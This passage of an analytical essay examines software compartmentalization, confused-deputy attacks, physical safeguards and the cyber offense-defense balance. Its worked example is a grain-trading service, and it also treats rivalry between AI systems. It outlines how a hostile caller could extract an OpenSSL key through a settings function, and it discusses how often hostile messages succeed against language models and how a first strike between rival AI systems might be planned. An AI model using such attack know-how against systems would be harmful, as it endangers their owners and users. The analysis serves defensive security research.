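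HACMS also had a shared mechanism, because the separation between compartments on the mission computer depended entirely on seL4. seL4's proof was valuable partly because it reduced the chance of a flaw common to all the compartments. Some enforcing mechanisms are much smaller. Fisher and colleagues list RockSalt, a verified checker for a browser sandbox, at 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof.

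Even when barriers fail independently, the attacker's chance of getting through all of them also depends on whether the attacker can keep captured compartments. Suppose there are three barriers, each gives way to 10% of attempts, and the attacker can make ten attempts at each. If capturing one compartment gives the attacker a permanent base for attacking the next, the chance of getting through any one barrier is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of getting through all three is about 28%. If the defender detects every failure and restores all the compartments, the attacker must start from outside each time. The chance that at least one of ten complete attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

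In reality, attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who finds a working method can use it every time, and restoring a compartment from a clean copy also restores the flaw. Restoring it helps mainly if the defender can find out how the attacker got in and fix the flaw before the next attempt.

### Links between compartments

Compartments have to exchange data to do useful work, so each link is part of the attack surface of the compartments it connects. Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how well existing software would withstand a hostile compartment. They studied 25 popular applications and 39 ways of dividing them, many of which other researchers had proposed. Their tool, ConfFuzz, simulates a hostile component by altering the values it passes to the others, and records any crashes. It found 629 distinct flaws, with at least one in all but three of the 39 divisions.

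Most of this code was not designed to treat other parts of the same program as untrusted. When two parts belong to one program, a programmer can reasonably assume that one will pass sensible values to the other. If a designer then puts the parts in separate compartments, that assumption becomes a vulnerability. For example, the image program ImageMagick lets a library called Ghostscript report messages by supplying the text, its length and the place to write it. If Ghostscript were in a sandbox and an attacker took control of it, the sandbox would stop it from writing to ImageMagick's memory directly, but the attacker could still make ImageMagick write any text anywhere in that memory.

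The number of functions in an interface barely correlated with the number of flaws. The web server Apache passes requests to its add-on modules through a single function, but that function hands over a record with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers to other complex records. ConfFuzz found 71 flaws at this interface. Moving the boundary inward, to a text-formatting library that one such module uses, produced 5.5 times fewer crashes. The new boundary had more functions, but the library depended much less on the server's internals.

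An attacker may also reach compartments that have no direct link to the captured one. The download program curl passes data from a library that handles web traffic to one that handles encryption. By corrupting that data, ConfFuzz could use the web library to crash the encryption library. In about a third of the tests that treated a sandboxed component as hostile, the component could crash more than one other part. A diagram of only the direct links therefore understates the exposure.

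Two of the divisions without flaws were safe by design. Each used a library that only received data, one to write statistics to a file and the other to keep a log. Since the library returned nothing to the main program, an attacker who captured it could not use it to attack that program. This is the idea of a data diode applied within one machine. The grain service could treat its map printer this way, but not its letter reader, because the other compartments need the reader's results.

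These figures come from unmodified programs, so they don't show that careful designers would make the same mistakes. In HACMS, the engineers planned narrow links and made the mission manager check the camera's data. But dividing a large existing program takes a lot of work, and Lefeuvre and colleagues found that repairs often require redesigning the interface. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* reports that developers of deployed software still mostly divide it by hand. Leading cryptography libraries have not adopted a workable division to protect their keys, although researchers have recommended one for years.

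AI systems may make this work take less effort. *Compartmentalization Aware Automated Program Repair* describes a cycle in which a fuzzer finds flaws at the boundary, a language model writes patches and another component tests them. The cycle has been tried on one sample flaw, so it is too early to say how well it works on a whole program.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can also misuse a compartment's rights without capturing it, by making it a confused deputy. Lefeuvre and colleagues found a clear example in the encryption library OpenSSL. Suppose a designer puts OpenSSL and its secret keys in a compartment of their own, so that the rest of the program can use the library but can't read the keys. One of the library's functions changes settings:

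1. The caller supplies the address of a settings record and a list of settings to switch on.
2. The function goes to that address, switches on the requested settings and returns the updated value.
3. A hostile caller supplies an address chosen so that part of a secret key lies where the settings should be, and asks to switch on nothing.
4. The function reads that part of the key, leaves it unchanged and returns it.

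The caller can collect the whole key by repeating the request with other addresses. OpenSSL is allowed to read its own keys, so the compartment boundary around it doesn't block any of these steps.

CHERI can stop this attack because the caller must supply a capability instead of a number, and the caller has no capability for the key. It can therefore ask the library to act only on memory that it could already reach. But CHERI checks access to memory, not the purpose of a request. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent a caller from using functions in the wrong order, for instance, and only partly protects against false values that don't involve memory addresses.

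The grain service would have the same problem with payments. Suppose the dispatch program, which hires trucks, is allowed to send the payment program requests to pay carriers. An attacker who captures the dispatch program can request payment for a journey that never took place. The request has the right format and comes from an authorized compartment. CaMeL, which separates an AI agent's planning from its reading, has a similar gap when the user wants money sent to whichever recipient a document lists.

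A designer can make the deputy harder to confuse by requiring evidence from a second source. The payment program might pay a carrier only if the dispatch program reports a journey and a separate compartment, connected to the weighbridge, reports that the truck arrived loaded. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this arrangement to a lock that needs two keys. The attacker then has to capture both compartments or deceive the one they haven't captured. The second report doesn't help if both compartments rely on the same forged delivery note.

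### Shared hardware

Compartments on one processor share its caches, predictors and power supply, and Spectre showed that programs can leak secrets through these shared parts. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* lists attacks of this kind against most types of compartment boundary, including kernel memory tables and WebAssembly, a format browsers use to run fast programs in a software sandbox. One attack completely bypasses Intel's protection keys, which let a program close off areas of its own memory. Designers can reduce many of these leaks by giving up some speed, but the review found that developers of new mechanisms commonly leave such side channels out of their threat models.

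A captured compartment may also disrupt the others by using up memory or processor time. The review found very few systems designed to prevent this, although users often need this protection. The need is greater on an aircraft, where software can't wait for processor time, than for a grain trader, who can usually tolerate a short delay.

The grain service could run its payment program on a separate computer, connected by a narrow link. This removes the shared cache, and a flaw in one machine's kernel no longer gives an attacker access to the other unless both run the same software. It also means buying and maintaining more machines. An owner might reasonably pay for this to protect the bank key but not the map program.

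### Authority worth stealing

Dividing a system can reduce the number of components with dangerous rights, but not to zero. Some part of the grain service must be able to pay for grain, just as some part of the Little Bird must be able to steer it. The buying agent may buy up to 1,000 tonnes a day at up to $210 a tonne, so the payment program must be able to spend $210,000 a day. A thief who captures that program can take the full amount, while a rival could make the agent overpay by only $10,000 a day.

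The owner can divide this authority further, for example among seven payment programs that each control $30,000. This would limit the loss from an attack if the programs' flaws were independent. But seven copies of the same program have the same flaws, so an attacker who can capture one can probably capture them all. Seven different programs would be safer, but they would cost much more to write and maintain. They would also need a coordinator to decide which program pays which bill, and that coordinator would become the main target for attackers.

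The payment program has an advantage over the letter reader because it can be small. It only needs to check a short request against fixed rules, not read contracts or understand the grain market. In HACMS, a component of this kind held the encryption keys, and the rest of the mission computer had to go through it to reach the flight computer. Compartments help most when a simple program holds the dangerous authority and the complicated programs have little.

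### Limits on what any command can do

Designers can also plan for the failure of every compartment. In the last phase of HACMS, engineers added a geofence, a program that overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. They proved it correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The geofence limits the damage even when a hostile command comes from a trusted component, but the other compartments also rely on seL4 for their separation, so a flaw in that kernel could disable the geofence as well.

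A limit outside the computer doesn't share that weakness. Steffenson, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that operators of power grids, water systems and similar services should put the worst possible failures out of digital reach. The laboratory has advocated this approach, called cyber-informed engineering, for more than a decade. His essay doesn't work through an example, but the grain service could apply the idea in several places:

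- The dryer has a thermal fuse that cuts its power at a set temperature, whatever the controller commands.
- Trucks load from a hopper that holds 40 tonnes, and a worker has to open a hand-operated valve to refill it. No sequence of commands can then put 60 tonnes on a truck built for 40.
- The service pays from a bank account that holds $210,000, and a person at the bank's counter has to approve any transfer into it.

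The fuse and the hopper work even if the attacker controls every computer on the site. The owner has to identify which outcomes would be intolerable, but doesn't have to predict how an attacker will get in. The bank account is a weaker example because it relies on the bank's computers and on a clerk whom someone might deceive.

Such limits also restrict the owner. Cofer and colleagues thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate operator may do with a military aircraft, since an order that looks destructive may be necessary. A grain trader can accept tighter limits, but it will miss a bargain that costs more than the account holds. If the owner raises the limit for each exceptional deal, attackers will learn to imitate exceptional deals.

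A safeguard that shuts off access after something goes wrong can't make leaked information secret again. Once a rival has learned the highest price the service will pay, the service can only change its plans. It can limit such leaks beforehand by storing less, for example by giving each buying program the price limit for one deal and deleting it afterward.

Small losses can also add up. If a hostile command can spoil at most $20,000 of grain in one silo, an owner with 200 identical silos could still lose $4 million when a single flaw affects them all. The owner could limit the total by having a person at each site switch on the dryer, so that an attacker in the network can reach only the silos where someone is already at work.

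## Who gains from the attack surface that remains

Spending limits and thermal fuses restrict what attackers can do after getting in, but they don't determine how often attackers get in. Writers on conflict call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Healey (2021) writes in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers have had the systemwide advantage in cyberspace for decades. But the defenders in that period were human, and Healey describes them as suffering from burnout and too many alerts, so the advantage may not carry over to a contest between two very capable AI systems. Physical attack and human error would give the attacker more routes, but the argument about the remaining attack surface doesn't depend on them.

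### Searching a fixed set of flaws

The best-known argument that defenders eventually win comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They ask what happens when both sides spend more on looking for flaws. Suppose the defender's software contains *N* flaws. The attacker spends effort *A*, the defender spends effort *D*, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, known as zero days. The expected number is

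E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) · (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The number of zero days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they are unlikely to find the same flaws, and helps the defender once it has found most of them.

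The effect on the attacker's costs is larger. If the defender has found five of the ten flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one zero day, but if the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all ten. Once the defender has found all ten, no budget is large enough to find a zero day, and defense dominance is complete.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two searches are independent, discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Dropping the first assumption helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. The third assumption matters most for a system that keeps installing updates.

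The argument also requires *N* to be finite. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. In *Vitalik* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin builds a wider case for optimism on a similar idea. He regards AI's skill at finding bugs as a serious but temporary problem, and expects the eventual balance to favor defenders more than it did in the past. He cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which also holds that defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

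Besides bug-hunting, Buterin's case rests on safer programming languages, sandboxes, better tests and shared libraries. These have been reducing the number of vulnerabilities for decades, and he expects AI-assisted proofs to speed this up. He disagrees with people who think that securing a system now means spending more on AI than its attackers do. If they were right, he says, safety online would depend on being large and on hunting down attackers around the world.

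### Failures that a repair doesn't remove

*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, emphasizes that a patch permanently takes a flaw away from attackers. This is why more effort on both sides eventually favors the defender in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a contest without this property, in which a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor per missile and each misses 10% of the time, 10 of 100 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many, 100 get through. The defender never stops every missile unless it has enough interceptors to cover the whole sky.

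Some of the grain service's exposure is more like the missiles than the list of flaws. If one hostile message in 500 works on a language model, there is no particular line of code to repair. Retraining lowers the rate, but if a rival sends ten times as many messages, ten times as many may work. False sensor readings are similar, because no patch stops a thief from imitating a physical signal. The optimistic result therefore applies best to ordinary software flaws.

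### One open path, or every barrier

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he considers how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument, but he doesn't try to combine them into an overall conclusion.

The defender's most important advantage is designing nearly everything the attacker will encounter and deciding which services exist at all. Lohn suggests that defenders could use AI to make more of their systems provably secure, which would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer ways in. Defenders can also run large models on powerful local computers, while an intruder inside the network has to use the victim's machines or send data out, and the defender may notice either. Defenders can also add delays, for instance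 by requiring a person's approval before anyone encrypts a disk or transfers a large file.

For the attacker, Lohn lists the advantages of choosing the target, the time and the goal, and of needing only one success. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR of ANDs". An attacker must get past every barrier on a path, but needs only one path. Suppose each path has three barriers and each barrier fails 10% of the time, independently. One path then works with probability 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 such paths works is

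1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the defender adds a fourth barrier to every path, the chance falls to about 9.5%. An attacker who can try ten times as many paths raises it back to 63%. One more independent barrier can therefore offset a tenfold increase in attempts. But barriers are hard to keep independent, as the example of compartments on a shared kernel showed.

An attacker needs only one route that the defender has missed. Lohn gives the example of a strong defender that closes a million possible routes and a weak attacker that finds only a thousand. The attacker gets in if any of the thousand is not among the million. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the attacker's prospects depend heavily on how many routes exist in total. If there are two million, the attacker can expect to find 500 open ones. If the defender has missed only 100 in all, the attacker can expect to find about 0.1.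 Lohn adds that if a stronger system finds everything a weaker one would, the weak attacker gets nothing.

The balance could be very different if the two sides aren't equal. Buterin's earlier essay, *My response to AI 2027* (2025), answers a scenario about superhuman AI by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo quotes Buterin's view that defenders should "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. He replies that armor isn't always feasible, and that defending AIs six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thinks a six-month lag would matter little because building physical infrastructure takes years. His argument is weaker for software, which an attacker can strike without building anything.

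### New flaws keep arriving

Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would decisively benefit if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. A simple model shows what happens when new ones do appear. Suppose 10 exploitable flaws enter the grain service's software each month, and each lasts half a month on average before someone finds it, fixes it and installs the fix. The average number open at any time is the rate of arrival times the average life:

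10 × 0.5 = 5.

The table varies both numbers. The last column assumes that flaws arrive independently of each other.

| New flaws per month | Average life | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | half a month | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | one day | 0.33 | 28% |
| 10 | one hour | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 1 | half a month | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | one day | 0.033 | 3.3% |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0% |

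Faster repair helps a great deal, but only the last row reaches zero, because no repair is instantaneous. The owner can use the same AI tool to search an update for flaws before or after installing it. Searching beforehand reduces the inflow, because the flaws it finds never enter the system, while searching afterwards shortens the time that flaws remain in the system.

An attacker can use an open flaw only if they know about it. Suppose ten new flaws appear each month and five are open at any time, on average. Suppose also that the attacker finds flaws as quickly as the defender finds and fixes them, and that chance determines who finds each one first. The attacker then finds five of the new flaws first each month, and knows about 2.5 of the open ones at any time. If both sides become 15 times faster, flaws last one day on average. The attacker then knows about only 0.17 open flaws at a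 time, but still finds five new flaws first every month.

How much the attacker has lost depends on how long an attack takes. Lohn counts this time as one of the defender's advantages, since intruders often have to explore a network and gain further privileges before they can do harm. An attack that needs a week would usually fail if flaws last only a day. But an attacker who can copy the price list in a minute still has about five chances a month. If the two sides are equally matched and both get faster, those chances remain until repair takes less time than the theft.

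The inflow of flaws may also grow. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of software and the number of systems to defend. Schneier on Security describes "instant software" that AI writes for one person or organization. Outsiders usually can't get the code to study, and some of it won't exist for long, but much of it will stay on networks for years. If the grain service has AI write three times as much code and the code has half as many flaws per line, 15 flaws arrive each month instead of 10.

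An owner can refuse to let this happen. A very capable system could also use AI to delete features, shorten programs and write fewer of them. Whether it does depends on what the extra software earns, much as the message formats a trader accepts depend on what accepting them earns.

### Verification and the inflow

Formal verification reduces the inflow of flaws because it excludes whole classes of them before anyone installs the program. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders lose if security is just a race to find bugs. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the table supports part of it, since a defender who relies on repair alone can make the number of open flaws small but not zero.

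Suppose proofs prevent eight of the ten flaws that would otherwise appear each month. Two still appear in unverified code, and errors in specifications, tools and supporting code add one more every two months. One example is the overflow in Lean's runtime, which anyone who rewrote a program in Lean to prove it correct would have added to that program. The total is then 2.5 new flaws a month. If flaws last half a month on average, about 1.25 are open at any time instead of 5.

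Buterin gives recent examples of bugs that proofs failed to prevent. In 2025 the cryptography library libcrux turned out to produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The cause was a routine for certain ARM processors, in a part of the library whose proofs were incomplete. In a related library, a malformed message could crash the program. He also admits that ten versions of Ethereum's core software could be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw, although he thinks this less likely than such a flaw in one of today's versions.

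False assumptions about hardware behave differently from coding errors. They may affect many programs at once, and Lohn notes that hardware flaws can be hard to patch. Suppose such a flaw arrives once every four years, with a new type of processor, and lasts two years until the owner has replaced the machines. The average number open is

(1/48) × 24 = 0.5.

The hardware flaw contributes less than the 1.25 software flaws. But if the defender learns to repair software in a day, the software flaws contribute only 2.5 × (1/30) ≈ 0.08, and the hardware flaw contributes six times as much. As the defender gets better at proving and patching software, a larger share of its remaining exposure comes from the physical machine.

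Two very capable rivals would therefore spend much of their effort looking for physical effects that the defender's model leaves out. Nobody can certify that a model includes all such effects, which weakens the step in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument where the defender covers every point. But a defender with simple processors and narrow interfaces might leave the attacker nothing to find.

### Discovery and repair in 2026

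Evidence from 2026 shows that AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic says its own model, Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Galois asks whether Mozilla will have to patch "450 more bugs next month", which implies that Mozilla had just patched about that many. Buterin reports that Mozilla believes it has come through the worst and that defenders have a chance to win decisively.

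Under the inflow model, the 450 fixes may come from a backlog that built up over the decades when nobody could search this thoroughly. If so, the monthly number of fixes should drop sharply once the backlog is gone, as Mozilla expects. Or new code may be adding bugs at a similar rate, in which case the number will stay high, as Galois fears. One month's total isn't enough to tell which is happening, and not every bug is exploitable. A few years of monthly totals, adjusted for how hard people searched, would be much more informative.

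Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) argues that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and that many systems can't be patched or don't get patches. It therefore predicts more danger in the short term, but an eventual advantage for AI-assisted defenders as AI gets better at writing secure software. Patches can also do damage, and Lohn cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which grounded airlines, as an example of why defenders can't install every change immediately.

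Test scores don't show whether AI is better at attack or repair. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected the best results they knew of in February in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Agents produced a working demonstration of a flaw in 28.9% of cases on one test and patched 22.3% of security flaws on another. The two tests use different tasks, so the small gap means little, and the scores predate Mythos. Results for detecting flaws ranged from 12.9% to 77.8% depending on the test.

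Zhuo and colleagues are more persuasive about costs. An attacker with AI agents can profit even when very few attempts succeed. If an attempt costs $1, one in 1,000 succeeds and a success brings in $5,000, then 10,000 attempts cost $10,000 and earn $50,000. Zhuo and colleagues expect such attacks to reach small and poorly maintained systems that weren't previously worth attacking. A well-defended grain service may not be among them, but its carriers and the maker of its silo gauges may be, and the service acts on what they send.

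This evidence is mostly about unverified software. Browsers and operating systems contain millions of lines of code, much of it old, that their developers wrote without proofs. The number of flaws AI finds there indicates how many human programmers left behind, but not how many would remain in a small system that a very capable AI had designed, proved correct and attacked before anyone used it. The weekend attack on lean-zip, which found flaws only outside the verified code, is closer to that case, but it involved one small program and one attacker. CSET, Lohn's research center, says in its summary of his work that defenders can gain more than attackers if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, but that this is far from guaranteed.

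### Stealing a secret and disabling a rival

The same small exposure can be very useful to a thief and almost useless to someone planning a disabling first strike, meaning a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to respond. Suppose two AI systems are rivals. One of them runs on 20 separate sites, keeps a copy of its plans at each, and could retaliate from any of them. The other has a 10% chance of being able to break into any given site, independently of the rest. The chance that it can steal the plans from at least one is

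1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each of 20 sites, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero. Even at 90% per site, the attacker would disable all 20 only about 12% of the time. The defender has the advantage here because only one site needs to survive, whereas in theft the attacker has it because one successful break-in is enough.

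This protection disappears if all 20 sites have the same flaw. If they run identical software and there is a 10% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it, the chance of disabling all 20 could be as high as 10%. A rival that fears a first strike should therefore use different software and hardware at different sites, even though this may make theft easier by giving a thief more kinds of flaws to look for.

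Political scientists have drawn a similar distinction. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* argues that policymakers confuse espionage and disruption with degrading an opponent's systems, and that the skill and cost required to degrade them favor the defense. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* compares the costs and benefits of the Stuxnet operation and concludes that the offensive advantage is weaker than many analysts claim. AI could change the costs, but a strike would still have to work in many places at nearly the same time.

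An attacker that saves up flaws risks the defender finding them before the strike. Suppose a strike needs five separate flaws and takes a week to prepare. If flaws last half a month on average and the defender is equally likely to find each of them at any moment, the chance that all five are still open after a week is about 10%. If flaws last one day on average, the chance is negligible. The attacker can avoid this problem by breaking in early and leaving hidden programs behind. Lohn says the long timelines of attacks help explain why states place such programs in each other's infrastructure during peacetime. Detecting intruders in its own network then matters more for the defender than patching quickly.

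Faster AI attackers could also make cyberattacks more useful in a war. Lohn points out that an operation that once took months might become quick enough to accompany a ground invasion lasting days, or even a missile strike.

### What rivals can't see

To plan a disabling strike with any confidence, a rival would need to know

- which sites could retaliate, including any it has never seen
- whether the flaws it holds are still open at every one of them
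- whether using those flaws would actually disable the sites, and for how long
- whether the other side holds flaws that would let it respond from somewhere else

The attacker can't test most of the flaws it has found without revealing them to the defender, which could then repair them. The defender is uncertain too, because it doesn't know which flaws it has missed or which of those the attacker has found.

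A defender can at least estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose two independent searches of the same program find 40 and 30 flaws, with 24 in common. The second search found 60% of the first search's flaws, so its 30 are probably about 60% of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 50. The two searches found 46 between them, leaving about four. If both searches use similar AI models, however, they will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of flaw that neither search could recognize. Similarity between tools helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it also makes it harder for the defender to know how safe it is.

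Neither side can use this estimate to reassure the other. A rival can't prove that it knows of no flaws in the other's systems, and if it reveals the ones it does know, the other side can fix them. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a dispute among theorists over whether states can infer each other's intentions from the forces they choose to build. Tanks and fortresses offer at least some evidence of intentions, unlike a private list of flaws. A program hidden in a power station could be there to spy or to switch the station off.

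One side might still strike first even if the overall balance favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of moving first as a separate question from how effective each side's spending is, and they model only the second. An attacker who knows of flaws that will soon be fixed has a reason to use them early, and a defender who suspects this may want to act even earlier. Fast repair therefore reduces the number of flaws available for a strike but gives attackers more reason to use each one early.

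The danger may not decline steadily as exposure shrinks, either. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterring attacks then takes expensive arsenals. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less costly. The model is about states and armies, so it gives no threshold for software, but it suggests that two rivals steadily reducing their exposure could pass through a period that is worse for both than the one before.

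Rivals can reduce the incentive to strike without knowing each other's flaws. Each could keep some means of response at a site that accepts no data from outside, runs different software from its other sites and is updated only by hand. Such a site would be of little use for trade, but a rival would have to consider that it might survive a strike. An inspector could also confirm that a building has no incoming cable far more easily than they could confirm that a program has no flaws.
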